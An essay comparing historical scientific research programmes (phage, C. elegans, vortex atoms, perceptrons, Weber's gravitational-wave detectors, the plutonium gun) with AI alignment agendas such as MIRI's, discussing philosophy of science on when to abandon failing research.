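Phage was less simple than Delbrück had hoped. When two related phages infected the same bacterium, their offspring mixed features of both. In 1949, after more than ten years of this work, he still couldn't see how experiments with radioactive labels would reveal the chemistry of replication. Three years later, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used such labels to show that phage carries its heredity in DNA. The discovery of the double helix followed in 1953, but it came from X-ray pictures and model building, not phage experiments. The phage group probably contributed most by training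 James Watson, one of the discoverers and Luria's first graduate student.

### Brenner's worm

By 1963 Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, thought his field would soon have solved its classical problems. He wanted to study how animals develop and how nervous systems work. In a letter reproduced in Hobert Lab's *Worm History*, he admitted that in these fields, as many alignment researchers could say of theirs, "the nature of the problem has not yet been clearly defined", so nobody knew which experiments to do.

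Brenner copied what had worked with phage, which biologists could grow quickly in huge numbers and which still showed the essential features of replication. He wanted an animal that would be as convenient for studying development. It had to breed fast, have few cells, suit genetic experiments and be small enough to fit in the window of an electron microscope. He searched zoology textbooks for a candidate (Ankeny, 2001). He first proposed the worm *Caenorhabditis briggsae* and later switched to its relative *C. elegans*, which is transparent and about a millimetre long, and completes its life cycle in three days.

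The 1963 proposal was to identify every cell in the worm and trace where each one came from. The task was huge but had a clear end point. Brenner and his colleagues spent at least the first five years mainly on the worm's genetics, and had found more than 300 mutations by the early 1970s. Other researchers completed the family tree of its cells in 1983. Around the same time, a team finished mapping its nervous system, largely by hand, from 8,000 electron microscope prints. They found 302 neurons with about 8,000 connections. Ankeny argues that biologists need this kind of description before they can test explanations.

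Brenner had hoped that the wiring diagram and the worm's simple behaviour would make it fairly easy to work out what each part of the nervous system did, but this proved much harder. Some of the greatest successes of research on the worm came in other subjects, such as how cells kill themselves during normal development and how small pieces of RNA switch off genes.

He could wait twenty years partly because of where he worked. Many neurobiologists were hostile to the project. But three scientists at his laboratory had just won Nobel Prizes, and the Medical Research Council wanted to give them excellent conditions, according to de Chadarevian (1998). An unknown group with the same proposal might well have received no support.

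A simple system helps only if it keeps the feature researchers care about. Redwood's injury filter was easy to test but lacked that feature, because it could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence.

### Turing, Kolmogorov and Shannon

MIRI's favourite precedents came from mathematics and computing, where someone had formalised a vague idea. Kuhn left mathematics out of his account of how fields begin because the first firm paradigms in mathematics date from prehistory, so these cases may be a poor guide to a field that has no paradigm. One can test the comparison by asking whether people were already doing the thing before it was formalised, and whether they agreed on what a right answer would be.

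Alan Turing's 1936 definition of computation passes both tests. David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any given statement of logic was provable. To show that there was none, Turing had to say exactly what a mechanical procedure was. He started from a person calculating with pencil and squared paper, who looks at a few symbols at a time and follows fixed rules, and reduced this to a machine with a tape. Alonzo Church had also reached an equivalent definition from a very different starting point. People had calculated by rule for thousands of years, so they could check Turing's definition against every method they knew, whereas MIRI had no collection of aligned agents to check its definitions against.

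Andrey Kolmogorov published his axioms for probability in 1933, nearly 300 years after Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. By then, insurers and astronomers had used probability for generations. Any set of axioms had to reproduce the answers they already trusted, so bad axioms were easy to reject.

Claude Shannon's problem in 1950 was even better defined, because chess has exact rules and everyone agrees who has won. To play perfectly, a machine that examined a million lines of play a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, so Shannon spent most of his paper on a program that looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, using values such as nine points for a queen and five for a rook. Later programs built on that practical method. His paper therefore supports unbounded analysis less than MIRI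 made it seem.

Other formalisms of the same kind did much worse:

- **Joseph Woodger** tried to put biology into symbolic logic in a 1937 book, *The Axiomatic Method in Biology*. Biologists had plenty of practice to formalise, but his axioms suggested few experiments to them, and most ignored the book. Delbrück started counting phage at about the same time.
- **Rudolf Carnap** tried to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis by logic alone. The best-known version, from 1950, gave any universal law about an infinite world a probability of zero, however much evidence supported it. Most philosophers eventually gave up on the programme, though Ray Solomonoff, who had studied with Carnap, took some of its ideas into Solomonoff induction.
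- **Richard von Mises** based probability on infinite random sequences, in which no rule for choosing when to bet could change the long-run frequency of wins. In 1939 Jean Ville showed that a sequence of coin tosses could meet this standard even though heads never fell behind tails, which a gambler could exploit. Most mathematicians preferred Kolmogorov's axioms.

Ville himself proposed calling a sequence random if no betting strategy could make a gambler rich from it, and logical induction uses a similar test. A failed formalism can therefore lead to a useful idea, though it may take decades for anyone to use it.

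The two tests also separate MIRI's problems fairly well. Logical uncertainty passes both, because mathematicians have always made guesses about statements they haven't proved, and they largely agree on which guesses are sensible. It is also where MIRI had its main success. Decision theory passes the first test, since people make decisions all the time, but fails the second, since philosophers still disagree about whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. The diamond problem fails the first, because nobody had ever built a machine that pursued a goal of that kind. This pattern comes from a handful of cases and is seen with hindsight, but MIRI could have applied both tests in 2013.

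### What the successful choices had in common

Scientists who disagreed about theory could still agree on whether a piece of work had succeeded. They could feel a shock, count the holes on a plate, check that a cell's ancestry had been fully traced or compare a new axiom with an old calculation. They were often wrong about what their work would lead to, but they kept getting results that other people could use. In alignment, human feedback on a model's answers gave researchers a similar way to judge success, while researchers in MIRI's secret programme had the least agreement to rely on.

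However, people remember these cases because they worked. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* points out that scientists wrote much of their field's early history themselves, and favoured groups that were easy to identify. Several other biologists made nearly the same bet as Brenner in the 1960s. Cyrus Levinthal chose water fleas and rotifers, Gunther Stent chose the leech, and Seymour Benzer chose the fruit fly after failing with a flatworm. Benzer's work on flies was very successful, but the other animals never attracted as many researchers as Brenner's worm.

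Delbrück repeated his own method too. To learn how cells turn a signal such as light into a response, he again looked for a suitable microorganism and chose *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalk is extremely sensitive to light, gravity and stretching. By 1969 he had been studying it for years and still expected organisms like it to bring great discoveries, but it never proved as fruitful as phage. Anyone who judged his method by phage alone would think it much more reliable than it was.

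## How did other sciences hold on to failing bets or drop them?

How long scientists held on to a failing bet depended a good deal on whether they had agreed what would count as failure. Max Delbrück studied *Phycomyces* until he died in 1981, and no single result gave him a clear reason to stop. Victorian physicists who thought atoms were tiny whirlpools took about thirty years to lose interest, having never agreed what would count against the idea. The physicists at Los Alamos had agreed what would count as failure, and they dropped a main design for the atomic bomb within months of the first bad measurement.

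### Vortex atoms

In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz worked out how vortices would behave in a perfect fluid, which has no friction and can't be compressed. He showed that in open fluid a vortex closes on itself into a ring, and that nothing can create or destroy it. In January 1867 Peter Guthrie Tait showed William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, an apparatus that made smoke rings. A month later Thomson told the Royal Society of Edinburgh that atoms were vortex rings in a perfect fluid filling all of space.

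*The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) explains why physicists liked the idea. A vortex ring would last forever, as atoms seemed to. Rings could also link together or form knots, which might account for the different elements. And because a ring vibrates at definite frequencies, the theory might explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. Sodium gives off two close shades of yellow, so Thomson suggested that its atom was a pair of linked rings. James Clerk Maxwell admired the theory because everything had to follow from the motion of the fluid, so nobody could rescue it by inventing a new force for each new fact. The mathematics was extremely hard, but he thought "the glory of surmounting" the difficulties "would be unique".

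More than a dozen physicists and mathematicians, nearly all British, worked on William Thomson's theory that atoms were vortex rings. In 1883 J. J. Thomson, who was no relation, calculated that up to six vortices spaced evenly around a circle would be stable and that seven would not. He concluded that an atom could contain at most six linked rings and could therefore combine with at most six other atoms. This limit agreed with the gases that chemists knew. But his theory also implied that a nitrogen atom combines with only one hydrogen atom, when in ammonia it combines with three.

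That same year, the engineer Osborne Reynolds proposed a test that the theory seemed to fail:

1. A vortex ring slows down when it gains energy, so the atoms of a hot gas should move more slowly than those of a cold one.
2. Sound can't travel through a gas faster than the atoms that carry it.
3. Sound should therefore slow down as the gas gets warmer. In fact, it speeds up.

The theory survived this problem because its supporters had many kinds of vortex to choose from. In 1896 the Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald conceded that thin rings in a simple fluid would not work, and suggested studying thick rings, spheres and "worm" vortices, some of which speed up when they gain energy. Mercury posed another problem. A mercury atom weighs about 200 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if both were thin rings, the mercury atom would have to be about 2,800 times as large, which experiments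 ruled out. FitzGerald thought that a thick, slowly rotating core would largely solve this too. As Kragh points out, the theory could have explained the weight of a chlorine atom, but it could have explained any other weight equally well. By the 1890s supporters had plenty of room to adjust the theory, although Maxwell had praised it for leaving them none.

Supporters could also blame the mathematics for the theory's slow progress. Tait thought that a complete analysis of two colliding rings might take Europe's best mathematicians two or three generations. William Hicks, the theory's most persistent defender, argued in 1895 that nobody could test it properly until the mathematics had advanced. He was probably right, but this meant that slow progress on the theory also kept it from being tested.

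Kelvin gave up on the vortex atom theory in about 1887, after trying for years to prove that an ordinary vortex ring was stable and deciding that it wasn't. The theory also hadn't helped him with electricity, chemistry or gravity. J. J. Thomson stopped using it by about 1890 without announcing that he had changed his mind, and later said he knew of nothing that it was "manifestly incapable" of explaining. Hicks published his last major work on vortex atoms in 1898. Kragh calls this "abandonment by exhaustion" and thinks the programme started to degenerate, in the philosopher Imre Lakatos's sense, soon after it began.

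Much of the mathematics was sound whether or not atoms were vortices. Students of fluid dynamics still learn Kelvin's theorem that the circulation around a loop of perfect fluid, a measure of how much the fluid turns, stays the same as the loop moves with the flow. Tait began classifying knots in 1876, hoping to match them to the elements. By the mid-1880s his papers on knots no longer mentioned atoms, and knot theory is now a large branch of mathematics with uses in quantum physics and biology. J. J. Thomson had discovered the electron by 1904, when he adapted his stability calculations for a new model of the atom. This model, which replaced the vortices with electrons, was also wrong.

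MIRI's work on agent foundations ended much as the vortex theory of the atom did. Nobody refuted it, but its leaders lost hope, and logical induction remains a good piece of mathematics. However, vortex theorists could compare their atoms with real gases, and they explained away the bad results, while MIRI had hardly any measurements to explain.

### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a learning machine, in the late 1950s. It had a grid of light sensors, which he called a retina, and association units, each connected to some of the sensors. An output unit multiplied each association unit's signal by an adjustable weight, added up the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. Whenever the machine gave a wrong answer, a simple rule changed the weights. If any setting of the weights gave the right answers, this rule would find one.

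For some tasks there is no such setting. The simplest is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs are *x₁* and *x₂*, each either 0 or 1, and the output unit switches on when

> w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

The weights *w₁* and *w₂* and the threshold *t* then have to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must stay off, so *t* can't be negative.
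- With only the first input on, the output must be on, so *w₁* is greater than *t*.
- With only the second input on, *w₂* must be greater than *t* for the same reason.
- With both inputs on, the output must be off, so *w₁ + w₂* can't be greater than *t*.

But if each weight is greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so the sum is greater than *t* and breaks the last condition. Training therefore can't find values that meet all the conditions.

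Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and has a weight of −2. Let *w₁* and *w₂* be 1 and let *t* be 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1 and the output is on. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the output is off.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved more general results about machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Each association unit in these machines was supposed to take input from only a small part of the retina. One task was parity, or telling whether the number of lit points is odd, which for two points is the same as XOR. They proved that parity requires at least one association unit to take input from every point, whatever the size of the retina. To tell whether a figure is all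 in one piece, at least one unit must take input from a number of points that grows without limit as the retina gets bigger. An ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily. The perceptron was supposed to work by combining information from many small areas, so it gained little if one unit needed input from nearly the whole retina.

These theorems were correct, but they didn't cover machines with several layers of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that such machines could do much more and that nobody had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert said very little about these machines. Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension to many layers was "sterile", but they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

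### How a theorem became a verdict

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field was in trouble well before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to antennas and telephone systems, where its learning methods worked well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and built a mobile robot instead, using the rival approach of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by rules. Neither group had found a good way to train networks with several layers.

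Rosenblatt couldn't get enough money for the large machine he wanted. His main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, usually made grants of $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give millions, but it backed symbolic AI. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, the book he wrote with Minsky, and said they had partly wanted to stop money and effort from going into neural networks. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons shortly before he died in a boating accident in 1971.

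Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970. He asked whether anyone could tell, by looking, if a newspaper photograph contained an odd number of dots. People are bad at this too, so parity was a strange test for a model of human perception. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the single-layer machine as a finished structure, when Rosenblatt's group saw it as "a temporary handhold". These were fair points, but Block had few results to support his claim that machines with more layers were promising.

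Olazaran argues that the broad reading of the book won because nobody was left with the strength to contest it. By 1969 symbolic AI had the laboratories, the students and most of the computers. In 1976 two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, even cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. That is poor evidence when the competitors have lost their funding. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, adds that researchers rewrote the official history after neural networks came back. Papert mocked the new version as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*

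Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology which holds that scientists can always interpret evidence in more than one way, so he looks to money and alliances to explain outcomes. He probably understates the technical problem. His own interviews show two capable groups leaving because they were stuck, and a Navy programme manager told him that a bigger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Funders had good reason to spend less on neural networks, but not to leave the question of multilayer networks to a few isolated people.

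In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, which solved the problem of training hidden units. The units in older networks switched abruptly from off to on, so a small change in a weight usually had no effect, and researchers couldn't tell which way to adjust it. The new units responded smoothly, so researchers could calculate how much each output contributed to the error, pass that information back to the hidden units, and train every layer by gradient descent. Rosenblatt had suggested the basic idea in 1962 but hadn't found a way to make it work, and Paul Werbos had developed an equivalent method in the 1970s, which few people noticed.

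Minsky and Papert were still not convinced. In 1988 they wrote that back-propagation was a form of hill-climbing, which had always worked on easy problems but become impractical on large ones. Developers now use it to train the largest language models, so this second forecast was even more wrong than the first. Minsky gave Olazaran a partial explanation, which was that an "efficient" method in the 1960s learned in a few thousand trials, while a million was acceptable by the time of the interview. Faster computers had changed which methods were worth using, and theorems about perceptrons could not have predicted this change.

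Outsiders could easily read too much into Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders in the same way, because it covered one kind of task. But DeepMind's researchers listed the limits of their result, and other well-funded groups kept working on the method, whereas hardly anyone could keep working on neural networks in 1970.

### Weber's detectors

According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne. A wave of the right frequency would make a cylinder vibrate very faintly. Weber hung each cylinder in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into electrical signals.

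Heat and passing traffic also make metal vibrate, so Weber put another detector near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for moments when both recorded a jump. To estimate how many jumps would coincide by chance, he shifted one record by a few seconds and counted the matches again. He found more matches without the shift than with it, and in 1969 he announced that he had detected gravitational waves.

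The sociologist Harry Collins began following gravitational wave physics in 1972, at what he calls the peak of the controversy (*An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, 2016), and interviewed physicists across North America. According to a review of one of his books in American Scientist, most of the groups that built detectors like Weber's saw nothing, and those who analysed Weber's experiments decided that his electronics were too noisy. The waves Weber reported were also implausibly strong. If they came from the centre of the galaxy, as he thought, the galaxy was turning so much of its mass into waves that it could hardly have lasted as long as it has.

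Collins noticed that the failed replications could not settle on their own whether Weber had detected gravitational waves. A detector that finds nothing counts against his claim only if the detector works, and the obvious way to show that it works is to detect a gravitational wave. But physicists could not use that test until they knew whether there were waves to detect. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress.

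Physicists settled the dispute over Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves partly by calibration. They sent electrical pulses of known size into the detectors' cylinders and measured how well each detector picked them up, and the critics' detectors did better. Weber could have objected that a gravitational wave might affect a cylinder differently from an electrical pulse, but he accepted the test. Collins thinks he thereby gave up a defence that was not entirely implausible. One leading critic, whom Collins calls "Quest", also seems to have thought that quietly publishing a negative result would not be enough, and set out to destroy the claim as quickly as possible.

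Other evidence avoided the regress. Weber reported matches between one of his detectors and another group's, but he had misread the time zones and compared recordings made about four hours apart. A method that finds matches between recordings of different events will also find them in noise. The other group also found a mistake in his computer program. So the physicists had better grounds for rejecting his claim than the regress alone suggests, although Collins is right that many had made up their minds before all of this came out.

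Collins (2011) recalls in *Gravity's Ghost* that by about 1975 nobody believed Weber except Weber himself, who never changed his mind before his death in 2000. The search continued despite his mistake, because general relativity still predicted gravitational waves, though far weaker ones than he had reported. In 1974 astronomers also discovered a pair of stars orbiting each other, and within a few years they had shown that the orbit was shrinking at about the rate expected if the stars were losing energy as gravitational waves.

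Some physicists improved Weber's method by cooling the cylinders almost to absolute zero. Others switched to interferometers, which split a laser beam and send the halves down two long arms at right angles. A passing gravitational wave makes one arm slightly longer and the other slightly shorter, so the returning beams no longer line up. In 1972, before anyone had built a large interferometer, Rainer Weiss of MIT worked out which sources of noise one would have to overcome. LIGO, the American project that followed, has two interferometers about 2,000 miles apart, with arms two and a half miles long.

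By the time Collins published a history of the search for gravitational waves in 2004, scientists had claimed to detect them 15 times in thirty years, and none of the claims had lasted, according to Chicago Reference. The LIGO team became so careful that it tested itself with fake signals. Collins spent 18 months watching its members argue about a small jump that appeared in both interferometers. The jump turned out to be a fake that a few colleagues had secretly inserted.

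On September 14, 2015, LIGO detected gravitational waves from two black holes that had merged more than a billion light years away. The waves changed the length of LIGO's arms by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton, which Weber's cylinders could never have registered. Weber's results were wrong, but his claim led other groups to build detectors, and several physicists in those groups went on to develop the methods that worked.

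Like the search for gravitational waves, research on scalable oversight has outlived its first methods. Researchers repaired debate after Barnes and Christiano reported the problem of obfuscated arguments. But physicists had a well-tested theory that predicted the waves and let them estimate how sensitive a detector had to be. Nobody has a comparable theory showing that people can supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

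### The plutonium gun

The Los Alamos laboratory opened in the spring of 1943 to build an atomic bomb before the war ended. At first it planned to use its two possible materials, uranium and plutonium, in the same way. A gun would fire one piece of the material into another to form a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction.

For this to work, the pieces have to come together before a stray neutron starts the reaction. If the reaction starts too early, its heat pushes the pieces apart and most of the energy is lost. The designers therefore needed a material that gave off very few neutrons. They knew this was harder with plutonium, so they designed a long, very fast gun and had chemists try to remove impurities that would produce extra neutrons.

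The first measurements of how often plutonium splits spontaneously were encouraging, but they came from tiny samples made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. The bomb would use plutonium from nuclear reactors. There, some plutonium atoms absorb an extra neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often than the kind the designers wanted. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned about this possibility in 1943. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group received the first plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found that it split spontaneously much more often than the cyclotron samples. Plutonium from the larger reactors being built at Hanford, in Washington State, would do so even more often.

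No practical gun could bring two pieces of plutonium together fast enough. Chemists couldn't remove the plutonium-240, because it reacts like any other plutonium, and separating atoms that differ in mass by less than half a percent would have needed another huge factory. On July 17, 1944, the project's leaders agreed to stop work on the plutonium gun. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, gave "over-riding priority" to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, much faster than a gun could join two pieces. He reorganised much of the laboratory around it within weeks.

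The leaders could move this quickly because they didn't have to persuade anyone that the whole approach was unpromising. Everyone accepted the same physical limit, and Segrè's measurement fell outside it. The measurement ruled out only the use of reactor plutonium in a gun, so the leaders kept the plutonium and changed the design. They kept the gun for uranium, which didn't have this problem. Purifying the plutonium also became easier, since implosion could tolerate more stray neutrons.

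It also helped that work on the alternative had already begun. Seth Neddermeyer had proposed implosion in 1943 and worked on it with a small group while most of his colleagues preferred the gun. The mathematician John von Neumann's interest had brought it more support that autumn. Without this work, the laboratory would have had to invent a replacement with about a year left. Even so, many people there doubted that implosion would succeed, and the decision looks wiser now than it could have in July 1944.

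The laboratory tested an implosion bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. In August the United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people. The designers' choices were good only in the sense that both bombs worked.

MIRI also dropped its main programme in 2020 because it was going too slowly for the time left. But Soares had no measurement that people outside MIRI could check, and no second design was already under way for the staff to join.

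## How can one tell a slow agenda from a failed one?

The leaders at Los Alamos knew the plutonium gun had failed because a measurement ruled it out. Most research groups never get a measurement like that. After several years they know only that they have produced less than they hoped, which would happen whether the agenda was hopeless or sound but hard. Philosophers of science have tried for decades to distinguish these cases by looking at an agenda's record, with limited success. They have done better on the question of whether anyone should keep working on an agenda.

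### Lakatos on progress and degeneration

Karl Popper argued that scientists should reject a theory once observations contradict it. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole series of theories instead. He thought every theory faces contrary evidence from the start, so Popper's rule would condemn most of the best science.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the theories in a research programme share a *hard core* of claims that its supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, supporters change other assumptions, which form a *protective belt* around the core. For example, astronomers predict where a planet will appear tonight by combining Newton's laws with assumptions about the masses and positions of nearby bodies. If the planet strays from its predicted path, they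 keep the law of gravity and look for another body pulling on the planet.

Lakatos accepted such repairs, but judged a programme by the predictions they produced. A programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival programmes did not, and some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their predictions keep failing. Newton's programme, for example, predicted when and where Halley's comet would return. Lakatos thought that Marxism had predicted the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society, and that Marxists explained only afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

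His colleague Elie Zahar later persuaded him to relax the test. A fact that was already known can still count in a programme's favour if nobody designed the hard core to explain it. Astronomers had long known of a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, although he had developed the theory to solve other problems.

Zahar's version suits alignment better, because most alignment agendas are attempts to build something and yield few predictions. The closest equivalent to a novel prediction is probably a result that helps with a problem the agenda wasn't designed to solve. Human feedback passes that test easily. Logical induction partly passes, since it helped philosophers but did little for people building AI.

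Lakatos's test also gives the right answer about vortex atoms, but it does worse on neural networks. Anyone who applied it in 1970 would have found a programme with few new results and no hint of what back-propagation would do 16 years later.

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating research programme could recover, and research on IQ later provided an example. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that research explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores had risen greatly between generations. Heredity couldn't explain so large a rise, so the environmental programme took the lead.

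### Feyerabend's objection

If a degenerating programme can recover, its supporters need to know how long to wait. Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that standards of this kind have practical force only with a time limit, and that anyone who sets a limit can be asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Scientists can't tell when to apply the standards without a limit, but if they set one, they will sometimes abandon a programme just before it recovers, which is the mistake Lakatos had accused Popper of encouraging.

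Lakatos answered that a philosopher could appraise how a programme was doing without advising scientists to leave it or funders to stop paying. Its supporters could carry on as long as they openly admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought this left nothing to enforce, since a philosopher could call a programme a failure but never require anyone to abandon it. Lakatos died in 1974. In his surviving letters he threatens to take Feyerabend to pieces, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they contain no developed answer.

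Feyerabend was right that a programme's record can't show when to stop. But the people deciding usually also know roughly how much money they have and what else they could do with it, and they sometimes know how soon they need an answer. William Hicks could wait for better mathematics because misunderstanding atoms for another thirty years would do no great harm. Los Alamos couldn't wait, and neither can a group that expects dangerous AI within a decade.

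### Accepting an idea and working on it

In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, two decisions that people tend to confuse when they argue about failing programmes. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, which requires evidence. Pursuing it means spending time developing and testing it, which requires only a reasonable hope that the effort will be worthwhile. A scientist can sensibly pursue a theory she thinks is probably false. So an agenda may deserve more work after a run of bad results, and a well-supported theory may deserve less because there is little left to find out.

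People who disagree about whether an agenda is "working" may agree about its record and disagree only about whether the remaining chance of success is worth pursuing. This explains much of the confusion over MIRI's grants. Daniel Dewey put the chance that MIRI's research would matter at about 10% and still thought it worth funding, which is consistent. Lichtenstein (2021) notes in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* that scientists can mean different things by "choosing" a theory, which makes it hard to see why they disagree.

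Laudan judged whether an idea was worth pursuing by how quickly it solved problems. This test favours young ideas over established ones that have stopped solving problems, but an agenda can raise its rate by choosing easier problems, and a slow one will always score badly. Other philosophers have proposed asking whether an idea keeps leading to new experiments, or whether its parts could eventually fit together.

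Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in treating the choice of what to pursue as an investment. Researchers should compare what they would learn from a project, and how likely they are to learn it, with the resources it would need. The main benefit Duerr and Fischer have in mind is the prospect of a theory with qualities such as explanatory power, coherence and agreement with the evidence. They don't expect anyone to reduce these to a single number, but they do expect people to be consistent. A reviewer who backs one project for its elegance, for example, should check that giving elegance the same weight in well-understood cases leads to sensible answers.

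The vortex atom, for example, was elegant and promised to explain a lot, so physicists were right to pursue it in 1867 by almost any of these standards. It still had both qualities in 1890, but the likely return on another ten years of work had changed. Duerr and Fischer's emphasis on costs is therefore more useful than their list of virtues for deciding when to stop.

Some projects can be defended as informative whether they succeed or fail. Before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists could argue that ruling the particle out would be just as informative as finding it. Paul Christiano made a similar argument for trying to align ordinary machine learning systems, since people would need to know if it was impossible. But researchers can learn this from a failed attempt only if they can tell an impossible problem from a badly run project, which MIRI couldn't do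 in 2020.

### How much does silence show?

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being sound, meaning that enough work on it will eventually produce a clear result, and that an unsound agenda never produces one. Let *r* be the chance that a sound agenda produces its result in any given year. After *n* years without a result,

> chance that the agenda is sound = 0.3(1 − r)ⁿ / [0.3(1 − r)ⁿ + 0.7]

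If *r* is 25% for a fast agenda, the chance that a sound one stays silent for four years is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The numerator is then 0.095, and the fraction is about 12%. If *r* is 5% for a slow agenda, the chance of four silent years is 81%, and the fraction is about 26%.

| | Fast agenda | Slow agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being sound at the start | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of being sound after four silent years | 12% | 26% |
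| Chance of a result in the first five years, judged at the start | 23% | 7% |
| Chance of a result in the next five years, judged after four silent years | 9% | 6% |

Four years without results are strong evidence against the fast agenda, but it would take more than 22 to make the slow agenda equally doubtful. The slow agenda's supporters are therefore right that a few years without results prove very little.

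Although the slow agenda is now more than twice as likely to be sound, it is less likely to deliver anything in the next five years. If the results will be useless after that, a group with something better to do should leave, even though the agenda has not failed. Over periods longer than about 11 years, the slow agenda becomes more likely to deliver. People who agree about the research can therefore disagree about whether to stop, because they expect powerful AI to arrive at different times.

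This also means that the lack of results gave the group little reason to leave the slow agenda. Its chance of succeeding within five years was 7% at the start and is 6% now. If 6% is too low to justify continuing, 7% was probably too low to justify starting, unless the deadline has moved closer or a better alternative has appeared. MIRI's leaders did come to expect less time, which could justify their decision in 2024.

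In practice nobody knows *r*. Suppose a sound agenda is equally likely to be fast or slow. After four years without results, the chance that the agenda is sound falls to just under 20%, but if it is sound, the chance that it is slow rises to 72%. So researchers who respond to disappointment by saying that the problem is harder than they thought are partly right. They are making an excuse only if they raise their estimate of the difficulty without lowering their expectations for the next few years.

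The example's weakest assumption is that unsound agendas never produce impressive results. Logical induction was a clear result, but reviewers could still doubt that it had any bearing on safety. If unsound agendas had a 10% chance each year of producing an equally impressive result, a result in the fast agenda's first year would raise its chance of being sound only from 30% to about 52%.

### Kitcher's case for dividing the work

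Unlike a single group, a whole field doesn't have to give one answer about whether to continue an agenda, because some people can stay while others leave. Kitcher (1990) argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a field is often better off when its members split this way. In the 1920s and 1930s most geologists rejected continental drift, since physicists seemed to have shown that nothing could push continents that hard. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology, even if it was an unreasonable choice for du Toit himself.

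He also thinks Laudan's distinction doesn't settle the matter on its own. A lone scientist who wanted the truth would normally work on the theory most likely to be true. Working on a less likely theory makes sense mainly because other people are already working on the likelier one.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods. If all ten use method A, they have a 65% chance of success. Eight people on A would have a 60% chance, because the last two add little, and two people on method B would have a 20% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

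> 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68

So the field does better with two people on the worse method. (Kitcher simplifies his algebra by assuming that both methods can't succeed, which would make the figure 80%.)

In one version of his model, *n* people on a method have a chance of success of *p*(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ). Here *p* is the chance they would have with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. With *N* researchers in total, the field should divide whenever

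> ln(p₁/p₂) < kN

Ten researchers should split between two methods, even if one is three times as promising as the other, as long as one person working alone can realise more than about a tenth of a method's potential.

If researchers each choose the more promising method, they will all work on A. Kitcher proposes ambition as a remedy. Suppose that a successful method earns a prize, and that everyone who worked on it is equally likely to get it. Suppose also that A would have a 63% chance of success with nine people working on it, and that B would have a 12% chance with one person and a 22% chance with three.

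1. With all ten on A, each has a 6.5% chance of the prize. Somebody who moves to B alone would have 12%, so one person moves.
2. The nine left on A have a 7% chance each. A second person on B would have half of 20%, or 10%, so another moves.
3. The eight left on A now have 7.5% each. A third person on B would have about 7.3%, so nobody else moves.

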